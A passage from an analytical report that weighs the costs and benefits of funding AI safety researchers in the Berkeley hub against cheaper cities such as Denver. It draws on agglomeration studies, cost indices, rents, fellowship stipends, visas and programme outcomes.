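| 0.0772 | Gruber and colleagues' spline | +1.7% |
| 0.143 | Wiebe's correction, groups drawn within each field and year | +6.5% |
| 0.219 | Wiebe's correction, groups drawn across all fields and years | +12.2% |

Output and costs rise at the same rate when the elasticity is 0.0525, or a gain of 3.7% per doubling. Studies that follow individual inventors suggest a gain between zero and 5%, probably in the lower half of that range. If so, costs in the largest areas rise somewhat faster than output.

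The two corrected values would reverse this conclusion, and the paper's curve with the squared term supports them. But splitting credit among co-authors may exaggerate the difference between small and large clusters in all of these estimates. Wiebe's largest group also doesn't match the 32 areas in the top part of the spline. The corrected values therefore give reason to doubt that large hubs are poor value, but they aren't strong evidence that large hubs are good value.

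### Salaries or computing

Few AI safety organisations spend like the average corporate laboratory, so the index may be a poor guide to their costs. Adapting it to them requires separate weights for scientists and support staff, because the two groups' wages vary differently between cities. Splitting the 38% weight for wages into 26% for scientists and 12% for support staff reproduces the published index for the Bay Area, Boston and Joplin to within about 0.1 points.

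Consider two invented organisations. One spends 70% of its budget on researchers' salaries, 10% on support staff, 5% on premises and 15% on computing and other inputs that cost the same everywhere. The other trains and tests large AI models, and spends 20% on researchers, 3% on support staff, 2% on premises and 75% on computing and similar inputs. Using the study's wages and property prices, their costs would be:

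| Area | Published index | Mostly salaries | Mostly computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 127 | 151 | 116 |
| Boston | 116 | 122 | 107 |
| Washington and Baltimore | 108 | 113 | 104 |
| Clarksburg-Morgantown (median area) | 100 | 101 | 100 |

The organisation that spends mostly on salaries could employ three researchers in the median area for the price of two in the Bay Area, so each Bay Area researcher would have to produce 50% more to be worth the extra cost. For the organisation that spends mostly on computing, 15% more would be enough.

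The second organisation benefits more from a good location because its researchers use expensive equipment. Suppose a researcher earns $150,000 a year and uses $600,000 of computing. If working in a hub makes the researcher 15% more effective, the organisation gets 15% more from the whole $750,000. This assumes the hub helps the researcher use the computing better, for example because a colleague spots a flawed experiment before it runs. If the hub only helps the researcher write papers faster, the advantage is smaller.

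Whether a cluster can provide a gain of that size depends on how much larger it is. The Bay Area's computer science cluster had 867 times as many inventors as the median one, so even a small elasticity would add up to a large gain. AI safety clusters probably differ by much less. These are the elasticities that would just cover the Bay Area's extra cost over the median area:

| Relative size of the two clusters | Published index | Mostly salaries | Mostly computing |
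|---|---|---|---|
| 867 to 1 | 0.036 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| 20 to 1 | 0.081 | 0.135 | 0.048 |

If one cluster is 20 times the size of the other, the productivity gain implied by Moretti's elasticity of 0.0676 would cover the extra cost only for the organisation that spends mostly on computing. These figures include only the effect of cluster size, so the Bay Area could still be worth the extra cost if it has better employers or mentors.

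The calculations also assume that employers pay local market salaries. An organisation that pays the same salary everywhere would avoid most of the extra cost, but its Bay Area staff would bear it through rent, and some might refuse the job. Scientists in expensive areas might also be paid more because they are more able, in which case the index overstates the cost of hiring the same person there. Gruber and colleagues checked for this by adjusting census wages for age, education and other characteristics. The relationship between costs and the number of scientists hardly changed, though these adjustments can't capture differences in talent among people with the same degree.

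Denver is in neither the ten most expensive areas nor the ten cheapest. Assuming it is among the 133 areas, its published index is between 92 and 108, so standard research costs 17% to 38% more in the Bay Area than in Denver. The range would be wider for an organisation that spends mostly on salaries.

### Other reasons to spread research out

Gruber and colleagues give three reasons why a government might spread research more widely even if output per dollar fell, though they don't put a value on any of them.

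One consideration is fairness, because research jobs bring income to the places that get them, and aid to those places can reach poor people whom other programmes miss. Children who grow up around inventors are also more likely to become inventors. A charity concerned mainly with AI risk may care about this less than a government does.

Spreading research also protects against local disasters, since an earthquake in the Bay Area would do less damage to a field with clusters elsewhere. It can protect against economic shocks too. Kodak's decline seems to have hurt other inventors in Rochester, and an AI safety cluster that relies on one large employer or funder could have a similar problem. A second cluster provides this protection only if it can keep working without the first, and a small group that relies on mentors in Berkeley might not be able to.

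The third reason is political, and the authors call it the most speculative. Voters may be unwilling to pay for research that benefits only a few coastal cities. If spreading the money more widely persuades them to support a larger research budget, total output could rise even though each dollar achieves less. This argument could matter for government programmes such as public AI safety institutes, though a private foundation doesn't need votes.

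### Later studies of the trade-off

*Right Idea, Wrong Place?* (Williams, 2023) asks whether researchers settle in the wrong cities because ideas travel imperfectly. Other things equal, companies in Boston are a fifth as likely to buy a Denver inventor's patent as companies in nearby Colorado Springs, but Boston inventors are 55% as likely to cite it as Colorado Springs inventors. Remote inventors therefore earn little from their ideas even though other researchers use them, so too few people do research in places like Denver. In Williams's model, the best taxes and subsidies shift researchers towards such places, which raises patenting by 3.6% and national consumption by just under 1% in the long run.

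In Williams's model, subsidising research in promising cities, those with few patents but many graduates, slightly reduced national consumption. The simulated policy was a version of the regional technology hubs programme in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $10 billion. Production workers' wages fell even in the chosen cities, because these workers lost more from weaker spillovers from elsewhere than they gained from local research.

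The model's case for Denver depends on how hard it is to sell patents at a distance, and AI safety researchers rarely sell anything. They may find it similarly hard to persuade a distant AI company to adopt a safety technique, but nobody has measured this. If distance doesn't make persuasion harder, the model gives much less reason to favour remote places.

*The Geography of Innovative Firms* (Chikis, Kleinman and Prato, 2025) considers a different way to spread research: instead of moving whole groups of researchers, a company can keep its main laboratory where it is and open small ones elsewhere. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *The Geographic Expansion of Innovative Firms* (2026), reports that when a company began research in a new area, local inventors cited its patents about 25% more after ten years. Other companies there working on the same technology became about 10%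 more efficient at patenting. Larger laboratories helped their neighbours more, but less than in proportion to their size, so the first few researchers in a new place brought the most benefit per person.

Chikis and colleagues put these findings into a model of the American economy and concluded that companies do research in too few places. In the model, a subsidy for each additional research location raised welfare by 0.43%, compared with 0.20% for an ordinary research subsidy of the same cost. Moving researchers between regions brought little further gain, and the best policy kept the existing clusters largely intact.

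A branch office in a hub can also carry knowledge back to a company's other offices. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* found that a larger cluster raises the output of a company's inventors in other cities, but only if the company also has inventors in that cluster. Gruber and colleagues' comparison leaves out this benefit, which would make a small office in an expensive hub more valuable than its own output suggests. An AI safety organisation might therefore keep two or three people in Berkeley and hire the rest somewhere cheaper. However, these organisations average nine staff, and many are too small to split comfortably.

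In the newest study, *The Geography of Research*, Liu and Su (2026) note that many major American institutions remain in older cities that people have been leaving, so research is increasingly far from where people live and work. They find that academic researchers gain from having more colleagues at their own institution, with weaker evidence that they gain from the wider cluster. Moving some researchers to large cities with relatively little research would therefore reduce knowledge output only modestly, and small benefits from better local access to research could make up the loss. Much AI safety research is free online, so better local access may be worth less in that field, but a strong group of colleagues in one organisation could still preserve most of the productivity that researchers would otherwise lose by leaving a hub.

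## What AI safety hubs provide and what they cost

Berkeley and London both have shared offices where AI safety researchers work near people from other organisations, and training programmes that pair newcomers with experienced mentors. Many of these publish what they offer, and a few also publish their number of applicants and cost per place.

### Shared offices

Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley, hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations, according to its job advert *Program Coordinator (UX)*. A sizeable share of the field's roughly 1,100 people may therefore pass through one building each week, although some of the 200 may not be among the 1,100.

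Researchers can use the Berkeley hub without living there permanently. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* lasts three to six months and is for people who already work full time on AI safety. Constellation pays for housing, travel and weekday meals, but not a salary. It sets no compulsory activities, but expects fellows to be in the office about three days a week, since meeting the other researchers is one of the main benefits. Fellows can stay for up to six months in any two-year period. Someone employed in Denver could therefore spend up to a quarter of their time in Berkeley without paying rent there, if Constellation accepted them and their employer agreed.

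The nearest London equivalent is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023. According to LISA's strategy, it houses small organisations such as Apollo Research, several training programmes and many independent researchers. LISA says programmes that move in get desks, meeting rooms, breakfast, regular lunchtime talks and 24-hour access. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, an organiser of one visiting programme reports that many of its researchers found collaborators in the building and that one took a job with another organisation there. These are the benefits a shared labour market should bring, but LISA chose which testimonials to publish.

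Independent researchers can apply for a desk at LISA or at FAR Labs, another shared office in Berkeley. Neither Constellation nor LISA seems to publish desk prices or waiting list lengths, so it's hard to tell how scarce desks are. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, tried offering co-working space in a new London office in 2025, which suggests some demand beyond LISA.

### Companies, government testers and funders

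Nearby AI companies and government testers supply many of the field's mentors. MATS, a 10-to-12-week research fellowship, has most of its fellows in Berkeley and some in London. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the programme starts with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects to one large group of fellows. The fellows then have about a week to try out projects before saying which they prefer.

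London has Google DeepMind and the government's AI Security Institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the institute's Parliament Square offices trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The institute's staff also supervise newcomers. LASR Labs is a 13-week programme at LISA in which teams of three or four write a research paper. Six of the nine supervisors it names from its current and previous rounds work at the institute or Google DeepMind.

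Being near funders may matter less. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million) towards the general costs of LISA, a London office, in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*. But one large grant doesn't show that distance makes no difference, and an unknown researcher with an unusual idea may gain more from meeting a grantmaker in person than an established organisation does.

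### Places and mentors

Training programmes turn away most of the people who apply. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications for five rounds, and MATS's *Summer 2025* gives the number of fellows and mentors for that summer. Together with the 2026 figures, they show how competition for places changed over a year:

| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
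|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 1,454 | 2,210 |
| Fellows | 98 | about 120 |
| Applications per place | 15 | 18 |
| Mentors | 57 | about 100 |
| Fellows per mentor | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Applications for the summer round rose by 52% and places by only about 22%. But MATS also went from two rounds a year to three in autumn 2026, so its places per year grew faster than its summer places.

Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* puts the acceptance rate at many AI safety programmes between 1% and 5%. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship at LISA and accepts 3.5% of applicants, or about one in 29. In a comment on the same post, Pivotal guesses that acceptance rates stayed roughly constant for about two years because programmes grew along with interest. Its fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

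These ratios overstate how many people the field turns away. Many people apply to several programmes, or to the same one repeatedly. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Some applicants also have little chance of getting in. Only about 600 of the 2,210 applicants reached the final stage, which is about five for each place.

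Even so, MATS probably rejects some people who would do well. In summer 2026 it put 63 people on a waiting list, more than half the number it made offers to. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. That figure covers only people who got in, who are more alike than applicants as a whole, but it suggests that the line between the last person accepted and the first person on the waiting list is fairly arbitrary.

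A shortage of sought-after mentors is more likely than a shortage of people willing to mentor. In 2025, 115 people applied to be MATS mentors, and 57 of them ended up with fellows. MATS may have judged some of the others too inexperienced, or lacked the money for more fellows. Fellows also want to work with particular people. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows.

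This shortage is mostly field-wide. SPAR, a remote programme, also reports that its mentors often have more strong applicants than places. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which can happen by video call, and many MATS mentors are open to supervising remotely. But remote fellows lose informal contact with mentors and other fellows, which MATS considers a core part of the programme.

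Desks and housing, by contrast, are local. Job openings are partly local. San Francisco had more than half of the vacancies in the 80,000 Hours job board tally, but people from anywhere can compete for them if they are willing to move.

### San Francisco rents in 2026

Rents in San Francisco rose sharply during 2026. KTVU's *Rent for one-bedroom apartments in this Bay Area city jumped 18%* (2026) put the rent for a one-bedroom flat at $3,790 in March. Song's *San Francisco rent prices hit new records* (2026) reported in July that the median had passed $4,000. It reached $4,430 in October, 26.2% more than a year earlier, according to La Vie Zine's *San Francisco rents soar 26% to record heights* (2026). These figures come from the listings company Zumper and describe advertised rents, so existing tenants may pay less.

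Other cities were cheaper, with the exception of New York. The June figures for New York and Boston are from CRE Daily's *San Francisco Rents Surge as National Averages Stabilize* (2026), and the figure for Oakland is from ABC7 San Francisco's *AI wealth ignites San Francisco home prices while Oakland stagnates* (2026):

| City | Month in 2026 | Median one-bedroom rent |
|---|---|---|
| New York | June | $4,660 |
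| San Francisco | October | $4,430 |
| Boston | June | $2,950 |
| Oakland | August | about $2,000 |
| United States | October | $1,519 |

Zumper attributes part of San Francisco's rent increase to hiring by AI companies. The city was also adding few homes, with a net gain of 2,669 in 2025, about a quarter below its ten-year average. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026), which uses a different measure, found a smaller rise of 16.9% in the year to June, while rents across the country fell by 1.5%. Both sources show rents rising far faster in San Francisco than nationally, but neither separates the effect of AI from other causes.

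Much of the 26% rise in San Francisco rents over a year probably comes from well-paid tenants bidding more for the same flats, since the city's population can't have grown by anything like that much. An AI safety researcher on a nonprofit salary has to compete with those tenants.

San Francisco rents also overstate what many AI safety researchers need to pay, because Constellation, FAR Labs and the main MATS office are across the bay in Berkeley. Rents in Oakland, next to Berkeley, are about half those in San Francisco. Over the foundation's three-year grant, a one-bedroom flat in San Francisco would cost about $105,000 more than one at the national median, compared with about $17,000 more for a flat in Oakland. A researcher who has to work from a company's San Francisco office every day would have to pay the higher rent or commute across the bay. An Oakland property manager told ABC7 San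 Francisco that demand from across the bay was starting to push up rents in Oakland, so the gap may narrow.

### Pay in Berkeley, London and elsewhere

Anthropic's four-month Fellows programme pays researchers in the same post $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada. At $1.30 to the pound, the rate Open Philanthropy used for its LISA grant, a London fellow costs about $3,000 a week, or 22% less than one in Berkeley. If a US dollar buys C$1.40, a fellow in Canada costs about $3,070. London fellows, who have a shared workspace and visits from mentors, therefore cost about the same as fellows in Canada, who work remotely.

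Anthropic pays fellows the same rate throughout the United States, so location affects a fellow's finances rather than Anthropic's budget. At October's rents, a San Francisco flat takes about 27% of the stipend, and a flat at the national median rent takes 9%.

Other programmes pay much less, and they differ in what else they cover:

| Programme | Where | Length | Stipend per week | Other support |
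|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | Mostly Berkeley, some in London | 12 weeks | $1,250 | Housing, $12,000 of computing |
| Astra, 2026 | Berkeley | 5 months | $1,940 | About $15,000 of computing a month |
| LASR Labs, early 2027 | London | 13 weeks | £1,150 | Food, flights |
| Pivotal, early 2026 | London | 9 weeks | £670–890 | £2,000 for housing, at least £2,500 of computing |

The MATS figures come from a MATS notice, the Astra figures from a listing called *Astra Fellowship*, and the Pivotal figures from Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. Rent matters much more at this level of pay. Rent on a San Francisco flat would take more than half of an Astra fellow's stipend, and rent on one in Oakland would take about a quarter.

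The stipends also give a rough idea of London's living costs. LASR Labs pays £15,000 to cover them for 13 weeks, and Pivotal's stipend and housing money total £8,000 to £10,000 for nine weeks. Both programmes' organisers seem to think a researcher needs about £1,000 a week, including rent. Permanent salaries can be considerably higher. LISA advertised for a chief executive at £95,000 to £125,000, according to Fox, although that is a management salary, not a typical researcher's.

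### Visas

A foreign researcher's choice of city may depend on which programme will help with a visa. MATS arranges American J-1 exchange-visitor visas for fellows in Berkeley but can't help with British visas. LASR Labs supports applicants for Britain's Government Authorised Exchange route. Constellation advises visiting fellows on visas but doesn't promise further help. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, so they need permission to work in one of three eligible countries before they start.

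MATS suggests its London office to fellows who have trouble getting an American visa. This helps someone who can already work in Britain, but a researcher who needs visas for both countries may have to take part remotely, if the mentor agrees. Fellows on a J-1 visa have to work full time, while MATS occasionally lets others work half time.

Successful applicants to MATS and LASR Labs have only six to eleven weeks to get a visa and move. MATS makes offers in early to mid-November for a programme that begins on 19 January 2027, and LASR Labs makes offers in November for a start on 11 January. There seem to be no published figures on how many people lose a place because their visa comes too late, or on what these programmes spend on visas.

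### Cost per participant

Kidd, a co-director of MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. If that covers the $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, $13,800 is left for housing, food, travel, office space and staff. A city where all of these cost half as much would save $6,900, or 17% of the total. The real saving would probably be smaller, since flights to a cheaper city may cost as much. A programme that provides free housing also has less reason to vary its stipend between cities.

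The cost of each place is rising, mostly for reasons unrelated to Berkeley's rents. For summer 2027, MATS is raising the stipend to $19,200 and the computing budget to $24,000, which together exceed Kidd's figure for the total cost of a place. If the other costs stayed at $13,800, each place would cost about $57,000, and computing would account for about three quarters of the increase.

At Kidd's figure, the money Open Philanthropy gave to LISA could have paid for about 40 more MATS fellows. But the two uses of money are hard to compare, because several programmes and many permanent residents use LISA's rooms, and MATS has used them too.

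Neither LASR Labs nor Pivotal seems to publish a total cost per participant. Pivotal spends about $1,500 to $1,800 a week on what each fellow receives, including housing, while MATS spent $2,250 a week in summer 2026, excluding housing. Most of this gap comes from the computing budget, so it is weak evidence about whether London is a cheaper place to run a programme.

AI Safety Camp costs far less per person than MATS. It supports people outside the Bay Area and London who work together on projects for three months. It asked for $70,000 to run 35 projects without stipends, or $300,000 to run 40 projects with them. It expected the larger sum to support more than 150 people, which is at most $2,000 each, about a twentieth of the cost of a MATS fellow.

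Very little of this difference comes from location. The camp pays a stipend of $1,000 to most participants and $1,500 to project leaders. That isn't enough to live on for three months, and the camp doesn't provide free housing, so people must rely on savings or another job. A camp run the same way for people living in Berkeley might cost about the same, and a full-time fellowship in Denver would still need a stipend, computing and mentors.

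### Results by city

Most programmes report that a large majority of their alumni stay in the field:

| Programme | Where | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mostly Berkeley, some in London | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field |
| Astra | Berkeley | More than 80% of the first cohort moved to full-time AI safety jobs |
| LASR Labs | London | 90% of alumni have worked in AI safety or security |

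The result for Astra comes from Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, an advert for the programme. The table doesn't show that London does better than Berkeley, because LASR Labs counts people who went on to work in the field, while MATS counts those who work in it now. The results also depend on how long ago people finished. MATS earlier reported 80% for alumni from before 2025, and the drop to 75% may reflect recent fellows who are still looking for work. MATS also warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and that successful people are more likely to reply.

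These figures don't measure what the alumni would have done without the programme. A programme that accepts one applicant in 20 or 30 picks people who already have good prospects, and some of them would have found jobs in AI safety anyway. Comparing alumni with applicants who just missed a place, such as those on MATS's waiting list, would be more informative.

Evidence on publications has similar problems. MATS counts more than 215 research publications in four years, but doesn't split them between Berkeley and London. LASR Labs reports that the main NeurIPS conference, one of the most prestigious in machine learning, accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 round. That is impressive for newcomers, but the number of papers was small, perhaps three out of about six, since LASR Labs mentions three at that year's main conference.

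New organisations are rarer, but some have probably had more effect than any single paper. About 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 founded an AI safety organisation or team, according to Kidd. The chief executive of one such organisation, Apollo Research, says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Apollo later became one of LISA's first residents in London. A programme can therefore benefit other cities, which makes it harder to credit the benefits to the place where the training happened.

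No published results seem to compare similar researchers in different cities. Anthropic could come closest to making this comparison, because its fellows in Berkeley, London and remote locations go through the same programme. Anthropic reports that more than 80% of fellows in one early cohort produced papers, but that figure combines all locations. MATS could also compare its fellows in Berkeley and London, though many choose London to be near a particular mentor, so the comparison would partly measure differences between mentors.

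## Would the next AI safety researcher do more in a hub or elsewhere?

Nobody has compared similar AI safety researchers in different cities, so the foundation choosing between Berkeley and Denver has to reason from evidence about inventors, costs and shortages of people. The case for Denver has four premises:

1. A larger cluster adds little to what a researcher produces.
2. A hub raises costs by a larger percentage than it raises output.
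3. Money limits how many researchers the field can employ.
4. Denver has enough colleagues and mentors for a researcher to work well there.

If all four premises are true, the same money buys more research in Denver. The case for Berkeley consists of objections to these premises and two further points, about influence on AI companies and the time it takes to start a new site.

### The case for hiring elsewhere

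Studies that followed individual inventors suggest that doubling a cluster's size raises a researcher's output by between zero and 5%, which supports the first premise. Wiebe's corrected elasticities for the largest clusters are evidence against it, since they imply gains of 10% to 16% per doubling. Splitting credit among co-authors may have inflated those figures, so a small gain is the better guess, though the data don't rule out a large one.

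Gruber and colleagues found that rising costs roughly cancel the gains from adding scientists to the largest areas. AI safety researchers are too few to raise the Bay Area's costs, so what matters to the foundation is that Berkeley is already expensive. An organisation that spends mostly on salaries pays about 50% more there than in a typical American area, and one that spends mostly on computing pays about 15% more.

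Some people avoid much of this cost. One commenter on *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of...*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, was spending a few months in San Francisco. ("EAs" are effective altruists, people in a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good.) The commenter slept in a very cheap shared flat, ate leftovers from the office, and spent about $1,100 a month more than in a cheaper European city. More than half of the extra money went on office membership. The office clearly helped the commenter work, though perhaps not enough to be worth $1,100 a month. Few experienced engineers with children would live like this, so the second premise is stronger for senior hires than for junior ones.

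Funders and applicants disagree about the third premise. lukeprog (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 with its main partner's money, and that when it hires one grantmaker too few, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. If so, saving $100,000 by funding a researcher in Denver achieves little, because no grantmaker has time to spend the savings.

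The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well. lukeprog answered that some groups could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, while others were waiting for a review. Another commenter complained that training programmes blame a lack of funding when they reject qualified applicants. Both accounts can be true, since a large funder may be unable to investigate enough uses for its money while a small organisation can't afford another salary. A foundation with a fixed sum for one programme is also limited by money, however much the wider field has.

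The case for Denver is weakest on the fourth premise. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many technical organisations lacked senior people to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Employers also relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted, and a junior in Denver would have fewer chances to earn those recommendations.

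Mentors can supervise by video call, and an experienced researcher needs little supervision. The fourth premise may therefore be true of a senior hire in Denver and false of a junior one. The essay on expensive cities makes a similar distinction. Its author, who lived in Oxford for several years and now lives in Sheffield, thinks people overestimate the benefits of a hub, especially after the first one to three months, but makes an exception for people early in their careers and for some in AI safety who need to hear rumours quickly.

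One reader had the opposite experience. After four years in London, they moved home to Melbourne and suspected that their impact fell a lot, even though they attended a conference or two a year. They thought living outside a hub does less harm if you are in the same country and time zone as the employers. Denver is only an hour ahead of Berkeley, so a researcher there should lose less than one in Melbourne, but these are two people's impressions of their own careers.

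### The case for hiring in the hub

If Wiebe's corrected elasticities are right, returns rise with cluster size, because newcomers help their colleagues more in large clusters than in small ones. Wiebe's size groups came from fields as broad as computer science, so it's unclear where 600 people in a narrow field would fall among them. But a group of five or 30 is small by any standard, so Denver would still be among the clusters where newcomers help their colleagues least.

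Even Wiebe's highest elasticity, 0.219, would make a researcher in a cluster of 600 only about twice as productive as the same person in a cluster of 30. Some people expect far more. A commenter on the essay about expensive cities argued that a better location could multiply a person's impact by ten, while frugality can at most save what they spend.

Influence on AI companies may be a better reason to be in Berkeley or San Francisco. The UK government's AI Security Institute opened an office in San Francisco partly to work more closely with American researchers. Mox reports, in planning notes for its workspace, that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was thinking of moving to San Francisco's financial district to be very close to the main AI companies. Both organisations need the companies' attention, so their choices are some evidence that being nearby helps them get it.

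But those companies are also expanding elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reported that Anthropic had taken London offices for 800 people, about four times its staff there at the time. OpenAI's planned London office has room for 544 people, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*, and the company wants London to be its largest research centre outside the United States. Cambridge Day reports that Anthropic is also leasing space for 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

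These offices make London and Boston, but not Denver, better alternatives to the Bay Area. They don't guarantee access to the people who decide how a company trains and releases its models, many of whom probably work at headquarters, but neither does an office in Berkeley. MATS Research notes that nobody outside a company can study how safety measures work in its products, and a nonprofit across the bay is also outside. Nobody seems to have measured whether a company is more likely to adopt ideas from researchers who work nearby.

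The remaining argument for the hub is that a new site needs organisers, who are scarce. Kairos and Constellation, which both run AI safety training programmes, say that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract five or fewer. They estimate that existing training programmes supply only five to ten new organisers a year. They made these claims while announcing a new programme to train organisers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But the claims fit Kairos's own staffing in January 2026, when it had three staff even though it was already supporting university groups and running the remote programme SPAR.

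The foundation could avoid the problem by paying one researcher to work from home in Denver, which takes no organiser. But that researcher would have hardly any colleagues, so the fourth premise would fail. Choosing Denver therefore means either using an organiser's time or leaving the researcher isolated, unless someone already living there can do the organising.

### A fixed budget or a fixed number of people

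Changing only what is scarce can change the answer. Suppose Denver has 30 AI safety researchers, about as many as the Toronto group described in *Announcing Trajectory Labs*, and the Bay Area has 600. Including overheads, a researcher costs $200,000 a year in Denver and $300,000 in Berkeley, the 50% premium for an organisation that spends mostly on salaries. Each Denver researcher completes one project a year, and the cluster-size elasticity is 0.0588, Wiebe's overall estimate for top inventors.

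| | Berkeley | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget of $3 million a year** | | |
| Researchers hired | 10 | 15 |
| Extra projects a year | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| **Only ten suitable people** | | |
| Cost per year | $3 million | $2 million |
| Extra projects a year | 12.6 | 10.7 |

The extra projects are marginal returns, so they include the small gains to researchers already in each city. With a fixed budget, hiring in Denver produces 28% more extra projects than hiring in Berkeley, because the foundation can hire five more people there. If the foundation can find only ten people it wants to hire, hiring them in Berkeley produces 18% more.

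The money saved by choosing Denver still has some value. Putting the ten people in Berkeley costs an extra $1 million a year and yields about two more projects. Each extra project therefore costs roughly $510,000, compared with $187,000 for an ordinary project in Denver. Berkeley is worth the premium only if the foundation has no other way to get an equally good project for less than $510,000. Coefficient Giving's standard for grants suggests that even a very rich funder sees other uses for its money.

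Including the cost of computing can reverse the result. Suppose each researcher also uses $550,000 of computing a year, bringing the total cost to $750,000 in Denver and 15% more in Berkeley. The two extra projects in Berkeley then cost about $580,000 each, while an ordinary one in Denver costs about $700,000. Berkeley is then better value whether money or people are scarce.

For a single hire, the two places give equal output per dollar when

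1 + cost premium = (researchers in the hub ÷ researchers in the other city)^α

where α is the elasticity. If the hub's premium is below this level, the hub gives more research per dollar, and if it is above, the other city does. The table shows the premium at which the answer flips, for a hub of 600 people and three alternatives. The figure of 160 is the rough estimate for London, based on job advertisements, and a lone researcher counts as a cluster of one.

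| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Cluster of 160 | Cluster of 30 | Lone researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No effect of size | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.035 | Gain of 2.5% per doubling | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 0.0588 | Wiebe's overall estimate | 8% | 19% | 46% |
| 0.143 | Wiebe, largest clusters, grouped within each field and year | 21% | 53% | 150% |
| 0.219 | Wiebe, largest clusters, grouped across all fields and years | 34% | 93% | 306% |

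For an organisation that spends mostly on salaries, Berkeley costs about 50% more. The productivity gain over a cluster of 30 exceeds that premium only at the two highest elasticities, and only just at 0.143. For an organisation that spends mostly on computing, the premium is about 15%, which the gain exceeds at an elasticity of 0.0588 but not at 0.035. The largest figures for a lone researcher are too high to take literally, because Wiebe found almost no effect of size among the smallest clusters.

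The table assumes that the employers are equally good, but a better employer could easily matter more than a larger cluster. Chandra and Xu found that life scientists who changed employers gained 50% to 60% of the difference in average output between the two. If the same holds for AI safety researchers, a Berkeley organisation would justify a 50% premium, even with no benefit from cluster size, if its average researcher produced 83% to 100% more than the average at the Denver one. That is a large gap, but it isn't implausible when one city has an established research group and the other has a new one with no senior staff.

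### Three people with different answers

If a recent graduate is willing to work on AI safety in either city, the field gains a researcher whichever one the foundation picks, so only the difference between the two cities matters. On the numbers above, choosing Berkeley adds 0.2 projects a year and costs an extra $100,000. The graduate may still have good reasons to prefer Berkeley, such as meeting future employers. But if their next job would otherwise go to someone equally good, much of that benefit goes to the graduate rather than the field.

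An experienced engineer who has children at school in Denver and can't leave will stay in ordinary software work unless there is an AI safety job there. Hiring the engineer in Denver therefore gains the field about 1.06 projects a year, counting the effect on 30 local colleagues. Even working alone, at an elasticity of 0.0588, the engineer would complete about 0.8 projects a year. The field loses much less from the engineer being less productive outside Berkeley than it would if the engineer never joined.

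This argument depends on how hard the engineer is to replace. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so the foundation could probably find a capable junior who is free to move. If the junior would also have left the field without a grant, hiring them in Berkeley adds as much as hiring an equally able engineer in Denver, or slightly more. The argument is much stronger if the engineer has rare experience. Kairos and Constellation believe the field now gains less from each additional researcher, particularly outside the top 10%, and employers interviewed by MATS Research wanted senior people who could work independently.

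Suppose a mentor in Berkeley supervises five junior researchers and raises each one's output by half a project a year, or 2.5 projects in total. Moving to Denver would lower the mentor's own output by about 0.2 projects a year, which is small compared with the effect of the supervision. If five equally promising juniors in Denver have no supervisor, they would gain the 2.5 projects that the five in Berkeley lose, and the field's total output would barely change.

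The result depends on how many juniors in each city need the mentor. If colleagues in Berkeley take over two of the five juniors without neglecting their own, Berkeley loses only 1.5 projects and the field gains about 0.8. If Denver has only three juniors worth supervising, and nobody in Berkeley has time to spare, the field loses about 1.2 projects. Supervisors are scarce, so those in Berkeley probably don't have spare time. But a respected mentor might also attract other strong people to Denver later. Agrawal and colleagues found that this happened after middle-ranking university departments hired a star.

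### The published case for more hubs

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* bases its case mainly on people like the engineer. It argues that many mid-career professionals can't move to the Bay Area, however convinced they are that the work matters, and that some potential founders can't either. A local workspace could employ them, house new organisations, and give remote workers somewhere better to work than home. The essay also argues that too much concentration leads to groupthink, and that researchers in Britain and the Bay Area already have different priorities, which improves debate in both places.

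The essay raises four objections to its own proposal. People able to start a good hub could do other valuable work. A community is hard to build without a workspace, which is hard to justify until the community exists. Hubs are expensive, although the essay says money isn't generally what limits AI safety. And if researchers gain a lot from working in one place, new hubs might do harm by drawing people away from existing ones.

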